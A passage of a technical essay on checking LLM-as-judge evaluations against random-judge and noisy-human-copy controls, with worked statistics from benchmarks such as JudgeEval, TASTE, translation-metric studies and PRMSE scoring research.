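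JudgeEval has five replications. The rubric for one of them, a replication of a paper called RICE, has 361 requirements. If the others are about as long, the random judge's accuracy has a standard error of only 1.2 percentage points. But a real judge that misunderstands one codebase can get dozens of related requirements wrong together, so five replications are too few to show whether o1 is really better than o3-mini.

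The o3-mini judge is weakest at grading whether code correctly implements a method. Its F1 there is 0.72, against 0.45 for the random judge, which is about halfway from the random judge's score to a perfect one. On whether results match the paper's, it has an F1 of 0.94, against 0.46 for the random judge, though the 0.94 is rough because only 13 of RICE's 361 requirements are of that type. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, grades only the code requirements, so it relies entirely on the judge's weakest type of grading.

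### Reviewers that reject everything

In 2024, Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues presented *The AI Scientist*, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. They also built an automated reviewer from GPT-4o and compared its decisions on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a machine learning conference, with the conference's own. The paper also reports results for a reviewer that decides at random and one that always rejects.

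The automated reviewer wrongly accepted 31% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 39% of the accepted ones. For people, the paper used an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. The corresponding error rates were 17% and 52%. Applying all of these rates to a conference that accepts 30% of its submissions puts everyone on the same footing:

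| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Always rejects | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always accepts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o reviewer | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When the conference accepts fewer than about 34% of submissions, the GPT-4o reviewer is less accurate than one that rejects every paper unread. All three uninformed reviewers have a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.50. GPT-4o scores higher, which shows that its decisions are better than chance.

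The paper described its reviewer's F1 as superhuman, at 0.57 compared with 0.49 for people. But the two figures came from different conferences, and F1 rises with the share of papers accepted. At a common acceptance rate, the gap nearly disappears. Scoring a reviewer that accepts everything would have exposed this, because its F1 differs between the two samples even though it reads no papers. The always-rejecting reviewer could not have, because its F1 is 0 at any acceptance rate.

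The follow-up, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), reports submitting three generated manuscripts to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. These scores are evidence about the manuscripts, but they don't help to validate the automated reviewer.

### A best score of 60% on 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether language models can tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and that all the others were within two standard deviations of chance.

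On 92 pairs, a coin-flipping judge has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/92}$, or 5.2 percentage points. It gets 55 or more pairs right (about 60%) roughly 4% of the time. Compared with a single random judge, Fable 5's score therefore looks like weak evidence of skill.

But Fable 5 has the highest score of the 19 models. The formula for the best of several random judges gives an expected score of about 60% for the luckiest of 19 coin-flippers and about 40% for the unluckiest. The real models cover almost exactly that range. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because similar models don't make independent judgments, but the result is still weak evidence that any of them is informed.

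The pairs aren't independent either, which makes chance results more variable. The benchmark draws its 92 pairs from only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in ten pairs. A judge might rank proposals by something irrelevant, such as the number of commas. If it happens to rank highly a proposal that the researchers also liked, it may get all ten of that proposal's pairs right. If each proposal is either always the better or always the worse one in its pairs, this judge's correctness on two pairs that share a proposal has a correlation of 1/3. The standard error of its score is then at least 8.7 points, compared with 5.2 if the pairs were independent, and a score of 60% is little more than one standard error above chance.

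There is some evidence that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when the model graded one proposal at a time. If the score were due to chance, more reasoning would not be expected to raise it. However, both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, and a gain of 12 points is about 11 pairs.

The lowest score, about 41%, could easily be bad luck. If a model scored that far below 50% on many more pairs, however, the result would suggest that its choices carry information, because reversing them would produce a judge that beats chance. Models' preferences could plausibly be opposed to the researchers'. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though the researchers' rubric in their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question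 raised accuracy by 17 points, but that is only about three of the 18 pairs tested.

*TASTE* is unusual in also having a positive control. Scores from researchers who had not discussed a proposal with the original rater agreed with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, on the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible. Measuring agreement between researchers had already been useful while Baig and colleagues were building the benchmark. At first, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, so no judge could have done well against those labels. Agreement reached 68% after Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments made with strong confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement further.

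A better judge could agree with the labels more than 77% of the time. If the labels and the other researchers' preferences are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time, and a judge that was always right would agree with about 87% of the labels. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

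The two controls are also too close together for this sample. A copy of the labels with 23% flipped would match the researchers' 77%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. This gives a $Z'$-factor of −0.07, even if all the pairs are treated as independent. An expert-level judge would usually beat a coin, but an 80% chance of detecting a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would require about 190 independent pairs.

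### The missing positive controls

None of these evaluations reports a noisy copy, and only some include a human comparison instead. JudgeEval's chart of cost and performance places human experts at a perfect score by assumption. Without a second expert's grades, one can't tell how much a better judge could still gain, as with *AMA-Bench*. Starace and colleagues put the cost of expert grading at about $1,200 per paper, so regrading all five replications would cost about $6,000. Flipping a tenth of the existing grades would cost nothing. It couldn't replace the second expert, but it would show what F1 the scoring code gives a judge that is right nine times out of ten.

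## Simulations that corrupt human grades on purpose

Some researchers have made noisy copies of human grades to find out which agreement statistics to trust.

### The score degradation proportion

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, by Colten DiIanni and Daniel Deutsch of Google, combines an exact copy of the human grades, a noisy copy and a random judge in one formula. The human grades are experts' scores for English-to-German translations. A translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major error, while a text that isn't a translation at all loses 25. The random judge draws its scores from the human scores, so it is a base-rate judge.

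Let $\theta$ be the agreement statistic, $Y$ the human scores, $X_{\text{noise}}$ the noisy copy and $X_{\text{rand}}$ the random judge's scores. The score degradation proportion is

$$\text{SDP} = \frac{\theta(Y,Y) - \theta(Y,X_{\text{noise}})}{\theta(Y,Y) - \theta(Y,X_{\text{rand}})}$$

The drop in score caused by the noise can be divided by the gap between an exact copy's score and the random judge's score. The result is 0 if the noise doesn't lower the score, and 1 if the noisy copy does no better than the random judge. It equals 1 minus the noisy copy's rescaled score, with an exact copy as the upper control. The division is needed because statistics have different minimums. On the 2024 English–German data, pairwise accuracy with tie calibration can't fall below 0.429, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.80 is at least 35% of its range. The same drop in a correlation is 20%.

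DiIanni and Deutsch compared four statistics: Pearson's correlation without grouping (global Pearson), Pearson's correlation grouped by segment (segment-wise Pearson), calibrated pairwise accuracy, and their own proposal, pairwise difference Pearson (PDP).

PDP relies on the fact that Pearson's correlation stays the same if one replaces the scores with the differences between all pairs of scores. If each pair counts in both directions, the differences have a mean of 0, and their variances and covariance are twice those of the original scores, so the factor of two cancels. Global Pearson therefore compares every translation with every other, including translations of different texts. PDP keeps only the differences between translations of the same text, pools them over all texts, and calculates one correlation.

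They then corrupted the human scores in four ways, at increasing levels of noise:

| Noise | What changes | Statistics that degraded least |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Every score, by its own Gaussian amount | Global Pearson, PDP |
| Extreme outlier | One randomly chosen score | Segment-wise Pearson, pairwise accuracy |
| System bias | All scores of one translation system, by the same amount | Global Pearson, PDP |
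| Segment bias | All scores for a text, by an amount drawn for that text | All except Global Pearson |

Random noise lowers segment-wise Pearson more than PDP because segment-wise Pearson gives every text equal weight, even when its scores barely differ. Suppose the scores for one text have a standard deviation of 5, while those for another have a standard deviation of only 0.5 because nearly all systems translated it perfectly. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, the two correlations are about 0.98 and 0.45, which segment-wise Pearson averages to 0.71. PDP pools the differences before computing the correlation, so the text with larger differences has more influence, and the result is 0.96.

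Noise lowers pairwise accuracy because the measure ignores the size of differences. The same noise puts two translations that are one minor error apart in the wrong order 24% of the time. Each such reversal lowers the score as much as ranking gibberish above a good translation.

Outliers hurt Global Pearson and PDP only when they are very large. If one of $n$ scores starts near the average and is then changed by $D$, Global Pearson falls to about $1/\sqrt{1 + D^2/(ns^2)}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the human scores. With 10,000 scores, lowering the correlation to 0.71 takes an error of 100 standard deviations, which is impossible for a judge that grades from 1 to 5.

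### The case for pairwise differences

PDP also did well on tests without artificial noise. For example, on the 2024 English–German data, it ranked the candidate-only sentinel metric lower than any other statistic did.

The other language pairs give mixed support. On Japanese–Chinese, the candidate-only sentinel ranks 12th on pairwise accuracy and 21st on PDP, but on English–Spanish it ranks 10th on pairwise accuracy and 7th on PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch trust the Spanish result less because so many translations had perfect scores. Every metric's pairwise accuracy was between 0.680 and 0.689, so ranks on that statistic mean very little. That doesn't fully explain why a metric that doesn't use the source text ranks 7th on PDP.

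They also scored two further rounds of human grades as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, the two rounds ranked first and second on PDP, scoring 0.568 and 0.548, compared with 0.501 for the best automatic metric. They ranked fifth and eighth on pairwise accuracy. On Chinese–English, the human grades also ranked higher on PDP than on pairwise accuracy, but an automatic metric still ranked first.

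The most informative test used "oracle" metrics, each of which finds every error of one type and ignores all others. Experts marked 1,884 punctuation errors and deducted an average of 0.14 points for each. The oracle that finds only these errors ranked third of 23 on pairwise accuracy and 15th on PDP. Across all error types, PDP scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average deduction per error and 0.40 with the number of errors. For pairwise accuracy, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.66. A developer who cares more about a few serious mistakes than many trivial ones would therefore prefer PDP.

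In the same data, the experts marked only 39 outputs as not being translations at all. An oracle that identifies those 39 and gives all other outputs the same score has a PDP of 0.459, higher than the 0.443 of the best real metric that year. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.431, barely above that of a constant metric. A high PDP can come from recognising a few complete failures, so the score is worth recalculating without them.

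### Does a better statistic degrade less?

A statistic that loses less of its score when noise corrupts the grades isn't always better, though DiIanni and Deutsch assume it is. Suppose a noisy copy has a correlation of 0.90 with the human grades and a random judge has a correlation of 0. The degradation is 0.10. Squaring the correlation gives 0.81 and a degradation of 0.19, while taking its tenth root gives 0.99 and a degradation of 0.01. For positive correlations, all three statistics rank judges in the same order, and each can be calculated from the others. So although the tenth root seems almost immune to noise, it is no better at telling judges apart.

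A statistic can also degrade only slightly because it is insensitive to an error that matters, such as system bias. A judge that favours one system will mislead anyone who uses it to choose between systems, yet Global Pearson and PDP are less affected by this bias than the other two statistics. The paper treats this as an advantage because statistics that compare systems' average scores are supposed to detect such bias. A developer who reported only PDP might miss the bias.

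*LexFlip* (2026), which tests metrics for simplified legal texts, uses a ratio of the same form, but in its case higher is better. It replaces the noise with a small edit that reverses a clause's legal effect, and the random scores with an unrelated sentence. A metric that only counts shared words scores near 0 because the edit changes few words. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) also treats insensitivity as a warning sign. It adds noise to the data that language-model judges read, and on most of its tasks with tabular data, the judges' performance did not significantly worsen as the noise increased.

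Discriminative power, measured on copies with different amounts of noise, is a better guide because stretching a metric's scale doesn't raise it. If people pass 90% of answers, copies with 5% and 10% of the grades flipped agree with the original grades 95% and 90% of the time, and their kappas are 0.76 and 0.59. The gap between the copies is more than three times as large for kappa, but kappa also varies more from sample to sample.

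*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that percent agreement barely distinguished the language-model judges it studied. It recommends Scott's pi, which distinguished them much better. Pi resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the pooled grades of the judge and the humans. Some of the improvement may come from pi's wider scale. A paired bootstrap of the differences between judges would show how much of the improvement is real.

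*LaajMeter* (2025) simulates models and judges that grade them with different amounts of noise and bias. In an example about translating old computer code, a t-test was not sensitive enough to the judges' quality, but Kendall's correlation worked well even when the differences in quality between models were known only roughly. The t-test probably failed because, with enough items, even a poor judge's scores differ significantly between a good model and a bad one.

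Collot and colleagues tested statistics by the decisions they lead to. In each of 100,000 simulated cases, a developer chose one of three judges by its score on 800 human-graded items. The judges also ranked five chatbots with known violation rates, using 200 answers from each. The best outcome was to choose the judge that ranked the chatbots most accurately:

| Statistic used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge |
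|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two grades) | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

Choosing one of the three judges at random would succeed a third of the time. Collot and colleagues drew each simulated judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than a coin flip. A developer is more likely to be choosing between competent judges, and the differences between statistics might be larger or smaller in that case.

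### A random judge and a noisy copy side by side

*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) tested a random judge and a noisy copy of the human grades alongside two language-model judges. Six models had each explained the same 25 pieces of code in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. One of seven experts graded each explanation from 1 to 7. The random judge chose each grade from 1 to 7 with equal probability. For the noisy copy, the researchers moved 10% of the human grades for each model's explanations up or down by one point.

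The alignment score is 1 minus the average of two errors. The first is the share of model pairs that the judge ranks differently from people, with less weight on pairs where the human preference was unclear. The second is the average difference between the judge's and the humans' mean scores for each model, after normalising both to a 0–1 scale.

| Judge | Ranking error | Score error | Alignment score | Rescaled score |
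|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judge | 0.475 | 0.347 | 0.589 | 0 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Noisy copy | 0.211 | 0.058 | 0.866 | 1 |

Fandina and colleagues conclude that both real judges align closely with people. But a judge that graded without reading anything scored 0.589, and the real judges' score of 0.74 is only a little more than halfway from there to the noisy copy's score.

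The noisy copy's score is surprisingly low for a judge that matched 90% of the human grades and was off by one point on the rest. Its ranking error is equivalent to putting about three of the 15 pairs of models in the wrong order. The six models' human averages were all between 4.20 and 5.08, so changing a few grades can make neighbouring models tie or swap places. With so few explanations per model, even an excellent judge could not reliably reproduce the human ranking.

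The score error is also higher than it should be. Moving two or three of 25 grades by one point changes a model's average by at most 0.12 points. Dividing that by the six-point range of the 1-to-7 scale gives an error of about 0.02, but the reported error is 0.058. The random judge's error should be about 0.13, but it is 0.347. Both reported errors would make sense if the normalisation sets the lowest-rated model to 0 and the highest-rated to 1, because the human averages span less than one point. If so, being equally harsh to every model would not raise a judge's score error, although the measure is meant to reward scores close to the human ones.

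The paper gives a single score for each control. If all pairs had equal weight, a random ranking of six models would have a ranking error of 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. This variation alone would give the random judge's alignment score a standard deviation of about 0.09. The 0.02 difference between the two real judges is far too small to show which is better.

### When people disagree, a random labeler looks good

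The experts in the COBOL study graded different explanations, so nobody could tell where they would have disagreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show why that matters in *Beyond Correlation*. They simulated items with two human labels each and varied the share of items where the two labels matched. One version had two possible labels and the other had three ordered ones. A random labeler then labeled every item.

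When many items had split labels, the random labeler seemed to agree with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is because two people who label an item differently already have zero agreement on it, so a third label can't do worse. As the share of items with matching human labels rose, the random labeler agreed with people far less than they agreed with each other.

Suppose two people grade 100 answers pass or fail, each passing half of them. They agree on 40 answers and disagree on 60:

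| Answers | Agreement between the two people | Agreement of a coin flip with the first person |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with matching grades | 100% | 50% |
| 60 with split grades | 0% | 50% |
| All 100 | 40% | 50% |

The coin appears to be the better grader overall. Kappa doesn't fix this, since it is −0.20 for the two people and 0 for the coin. Two people who guessed would agree on about half the answers, so this much disagreement is unlikely in a full sample, but selecting the answers that people found controversial can easily produce it.

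Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real judges. One dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and five people had labeled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, with its most common answer over 20 runs as its label. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha:

| Human labels | Share of items | Between people | Between judge and human majority |
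|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to match people. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion caused by noisy labels, because the judge does much worse than people on the items where all five human graders agree. They recommend always reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

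The advice is good, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The items in the second row were selected because the five people agreed on them, so their alpha has to be 1.00. A sixth person would not always agree with them either. We can estimate how often one would from the same data by leaving out one of the five people at random and keeping the items on which the other four agree. This keeps all of the unanimous items and a fifth of those with one dissenter. The left-out person agrees with the other four on 58/(58 + 5), or 92%, of these items. The judge agreed with the majority on 89% of the unanimous items and 78% of those with one dissenter, or 88% of this selection. It is therefore about four points behind a person, rather than the 11 points suggested by the original comparison.

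On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for a person and 80% for the judge. The judge is much worse than a person there, even though its overall alpha of 0.63 is only slightly below the alpha of 0.68 between people.

For subjective ratings, where several answers may be reasonable, Elangovan and colleagues propose a different statistic. It groups items by their median human rating and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of human and machine ratings within each group. A perfect score is 0, and shuffling the human ratings among the items in a group would leave it at 0, so the statistic can't detect errors that cancel out within a group. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting the statistic together with agreement on individual items.

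### PRMSE and simulated scoring systems

Splitting items by human agreement shows where noisy grades distort a comparison. Researchers in educational testing have tried to subtract the noise instead, using PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. PRMSE compares a judge's grade with the true grade, defined as the average that an unlimited number of graders would give.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on simulated data. They drew 10,000 true scores between 1 and 6 from a bell curve and added random errors to simulate 200 human raters. The raters belonged to four groups, with average correlations of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 between members of the same group. The researchers also simulated 25 automatic scoring systems at five levels of quality, ranging from no better than a constant at predicting the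 true scores to almost perfect.

First they took one good system, whose errors had a fifth of the variance of the true scores, and compared it with pairs of raters from each group. The system's scores never changed, but most of the statistics did:

| Statistic, using the average of two raters | Least reliable raters | Most reliable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| $R^2$ (share of variance in human scores explained) | 0.43 | 0.71 |

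PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, also rose with the raters' reliability. The simulation's settings imply a kappa of about 0.56 against a single rater from the least reliable group and 0.81 against one from the most reliable.

Test developers often try to correct for unreliable raters by subtracting the system's correlation with them from their correlation with each other. This didn't work, because the difference for the same system varied from −0.05 to −0.30.

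Loukina and colleagues then gave each of the 25 systems a different pair of raters, as happens when separate studies use separate datasets. Correlation, kappa and $R^2$ still identified the worst systems but ranked many of the others in the wrong order. The difference between correlations placed some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones. The PRMSE ranking was consistent with the true order.

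### How PRMSE removes the raters' errors

If $M$ is the judge's score and $T$ the true score, then

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Nobody can observe $T$, but two human grades per item are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be those grades and $\bar H$ their average. The variance of one rater's errors is half the average squared difference between the two grades:

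$$V_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\big[(H_1-H_2)^2\big]$$

The average of two grades has half as much error variance as one grade. Subtracting this amount from the judge's observed error and from the observed variance gives

$$\text{PRMSE} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean}[(M-\bar H)^2] - V_e/2}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar H) - V_e/2}$$

Suppose the average human grades have a variance of 0.80, the judge's mean squared difference from them is 0.30, and $V_e$ is 0.40. Without a correction, $R^2$ is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.63. PRMSE is 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83. If less careful raters had graded the same items, with a $V_e$ of 1.20, the variance of the average grades would be 1.20 and the judge's mean squared difference would be 0.70. $R^2$ would fall to 0.42, but PRMSE would still be 0.83.

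On PRMSE, a judge that always gives the mean grade scores 0, but a base-rate judge scores below −1 because its random variation adds to the error. An exact copy of the average human grades scores above 1 (1.33 in the example), because the formula subtracts $V_e/2$ even though the observed error is zero. A copy of one of the two raters scores exactly 1, however careless that rater was. A realistic positive control therefore needs grades from a third person.

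Loukina and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign that too few items have two human grades. Human grades leaking into the judge's column would also produce values above 1. With 100 items graded twice and the least reliable raters, their estimates for a single system differed by as much as 1.01, and some were around 1.6. With 1,000 such items, the estimates differed by 0.24, or by 0.06 with the most reliable raters. They recommend at least 1,000 items with two grades, or about 500 if the correlation between raters is above 0.65. The number of these items matters, rather than their share of the dataset.

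The simulation favours PRMSE in one respect, because the simulated raters made independent errors, as the formula assumes. When real raters make the same mistakes on hard items, those mistakes distort both PRMSE and the ceiling. Loukina and colleagues leave such cases to future research. A simulation of them would only need to correlate the two raters' errors on each item.

PRMSE is now in use for language-model judges. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models released in 2025 grade 822 student responses from Massachusetts state tests. These are some of the results:

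| Model and task | Quadratic-weighted kappa | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 0.951 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 0.808 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading comprehension | 0.890 | 0.941 |
| GPT-5, written expression | 0.495 | 0.231 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has almost the same kappa in mathematics and science, but its PRMSE is 0.11 higher in science. Less reliable human grades in science could explain this, since PRMSE, unlike kappa, corrects for them. Chance could also explain it, because each model graded only 110 to 310 responses per subject, well below the recommended 1,000.

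Tian and colleagues treat a PRMSE above 0.75 as acceptable and one below 0.50 as inadequate. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, which deliberately altered automatic scores to measure the effect on PRMSE, reports that there is no established threshold. A developer can set one by deciding how large an error is acceptable. When true scores have a standard deviation of 0.74, as in the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, a PRMSE of 0.75 corresponds to a typical error of 0.37 points.

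## Misleading judges that both controls fail to expose

A judge's error is systematic if something about the answer helps to predict it, such as the answer's length, the chatbot that wrote it or the fact that people failed it. Otherwise, the error is random. An ordinary noisy copy makes only random errors and a random judge grades at random, but real judges make many systematic errors. The random judge can therefore score near zero and the noisy copy can score high, while a real judge scores well despite making errors that neither control makes.

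The distinction matters when someone combines many grades. Random flips shrink the differences between chatbots' pass rates, but on a large sample they leave the order intact. They also tend to cancel out when several judges vote. If three noisy copies each had 8% of their grades flipped independently, their majority vote would match the human grades 98% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 93.3% of the time because they tended to fail on the same pairs.

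Running the same judge again doesn't reveal systematic errors either. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picks the answer in position A is perfectly consistent from run to run.

### Leniency

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. Each model then graded the feedback from all 14 as valid or invalid, and experts graded the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges' accuracy still looked high.

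Suppose such a judge grades 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid. It accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. The noisy copy below makes the same number of errors:

| | Humans: valid | Humans: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge: valid | 888 | 56 |
| Lenient judge: invalid | 37 | 19 |
| Noisy copy: valid | 839 | 7 |
| Noisy copy: invalid | 86 | 68 |

The lenient judge and the noisy copy of the human grades both agree with people on 90.7% of the comments, while a judge that guessed randomly at the base rate would agree on 86%. But the noisy copy catches 68 of the 75 invalid comments, and the lenient judge catches only 19. A judge that accepted every comment would agree with people on 92.5% of them.

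Kappa separates the lenient judge (0.24) from the copy (0.55), but it doesn't show what is wrong with the lenient judge. A copy with 23% of its grades flipped would also have a kappa of 0.24, yet it would catch 77% of the invalid comments.

The lenient judge gives the better estimate of overall quality on this sample. It marks 94.4% of the comments as valid, against a true figure of 92.5%, while the copy marks 84.6% as valid. Leniency does more harm when the judge compares models. Experts accepted 95.4% of the comments by Claude 3 Opus and 86.5% of those by GPT-4. The judge in the table, with a Youden's $J$ of 0.21, would shrink this gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9.

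A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and all 14 missed more than a quarter of them. If each judge had independently caught 20%, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges rejected it raised the share caught to 30.9%. Estimating each judge's sensitivity and specificity from human grades and correcting for them worked best. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points with this correction and 2.8 with the four-vote rule.

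Judges differ in how lenient they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments in this study but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 of 50 items and too strict on one, and three other judges were also too lenient more often than too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a judge of legal answers that was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, rejected 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Its grades would therefore put the accuracy of the model it graded at 62%, compared with 72% by human grades.

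Using real people as the positive control doesn't help if the statistic is percent agreement. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) used 348 pairs of English sentences, each with one sentence intended to be acceptable and one not. About 20 people had judged each pair, and 19 pairs were faulty in that no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. When three language models chose a sentence from each pair, they agreed with the majority of held-out people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a panel of five people agreed on 93.4%. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%. A judge that always chose the intended sentence would have agreed with people on about 94.5% of pairs.

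The models' errors also raised other language models' scores. Tang and Qu combined the English pairs with a larger set in Quebec French and used one model's ratings to filter them. Ten other language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the sound pairs that the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number at random didn't change it. A filter with random errors would have raised their accuracy much less.

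### Bias toward particular systems

High agreement does little to limit a judge's bias toward the system it grades, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Let $a$ be the share of a chatbot's answers that the judge wrongly passes and $c$ the share that it wrongly fails. The agreement rate $r$ and the bias in the reported pass rate are

$$r = 1 - (a + c), \qquad \text{bias} = a - c$$

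A judge's agreement with human grades depends on the sum of its wrong passes and wrong fails, while its bias depends on the difference between them. If the agreement rate is $r$ and all the errors go one way, the bias is $1-r$ in that direction. A judge could be too generous to one chatbot and too harsh on another, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if their true pass rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$. With 90% agreement, that is 20 percentage points.

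Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers from chatbot A and 100 from chatbot B:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 80% | 70% |
| Even-handed judge: wrongly passed, wrongly failed | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Even-handed judge: reported pass rate | 80% | 70% |
| Partial judge: wrongly passed, wrongly failed | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Partial judge: reported pass rate | 70% | 80% |

Both judges agree with people on 90% of each chatbot's answers. Across all 200 answers, the judges also have identical confusion tables, with 10 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails each, so their kappa, sensitivity and specificity are the same. But the partial judge ranks the chatbots in the wrong order. A noisy copy with 10% of its grades flipped would give A 74% and B 66% on average, which is the right order.

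The reversal is unavoidable when the questions are yes/no and two better models are right on every question the judge gets right. Suppose the judge gets 84 of 100 questions right and its answers serve as the key. A model with 89 right answers matches the key on 95 questions, because it contradicts the key only on five that the key gets wrong. A model with 94 right answers contradicts it on ten and matches it on only 90, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice benchmark, to grade ten leading models, and the ranking changed substantially.

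A developer can estimate the bias for each chatbot from a few human grades and subtract it. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the chatbot's pass rate, no unbiased correction of this kind can help more than doubling the number of human grades would.

Rankings of real systems may be too short to show whether a judge's errors are systematic. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a majority vote of all five judges agreed with the human votes almost equally, with kappas of 0.266 and 0.267. Haiku's ranking of the nine systems had a Kendall's correlation of 0.889 with the human ranking, while the majority vote's ranking had 0.778. That gap amounts to only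 two of the 36 pairs of systems, so it could be luck.

Han and Kim also simulated a counterpart of each judge that had the same rates of ties and agreement but made its errors at random, much like a noisy copy. Every real judge's rank correlation fell within the range that its counterpart produced in 95% of the simulations. But breaking the verdicts down by provider showed that three of the five judges favored systems from their own provider more than voters did, and that GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's.

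A judge with low agreement can still be useful for ranking systems. Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favorite in 22 of those, although their kappas were only about 0.3. Many of their disagreements with individual voters evidently cancelled out. Luna found a statistically significant winner in 14 of the 23 pairs, but its winner was the voters' favorite in only seven.

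### Close competitors

A judge can put a wide range of models in nearly the right order and still often misorder similar ones. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, compared popular automatic evaluations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. One was a version of AlpacaEval, which scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. Its Kendall's correlation with the human ranking was 0.869 across all models, but only 0.196 across pairs whose AlpacaEval scores differed by less than two points, a typical improvement in recent papers. For Arena-Hard, another of the evaluations, the correlation fell from 0.773 to 0.207.

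The errors don't have to be systematic to cause this drop. Suppose the models' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 points, as do, very roughly, the win rates that Xu and colleagues list for 20 models. One can then calculate what a noisy copy of the human scores would get if it had just enough Gaussian noise to match AlpacaEval's overall correlation:

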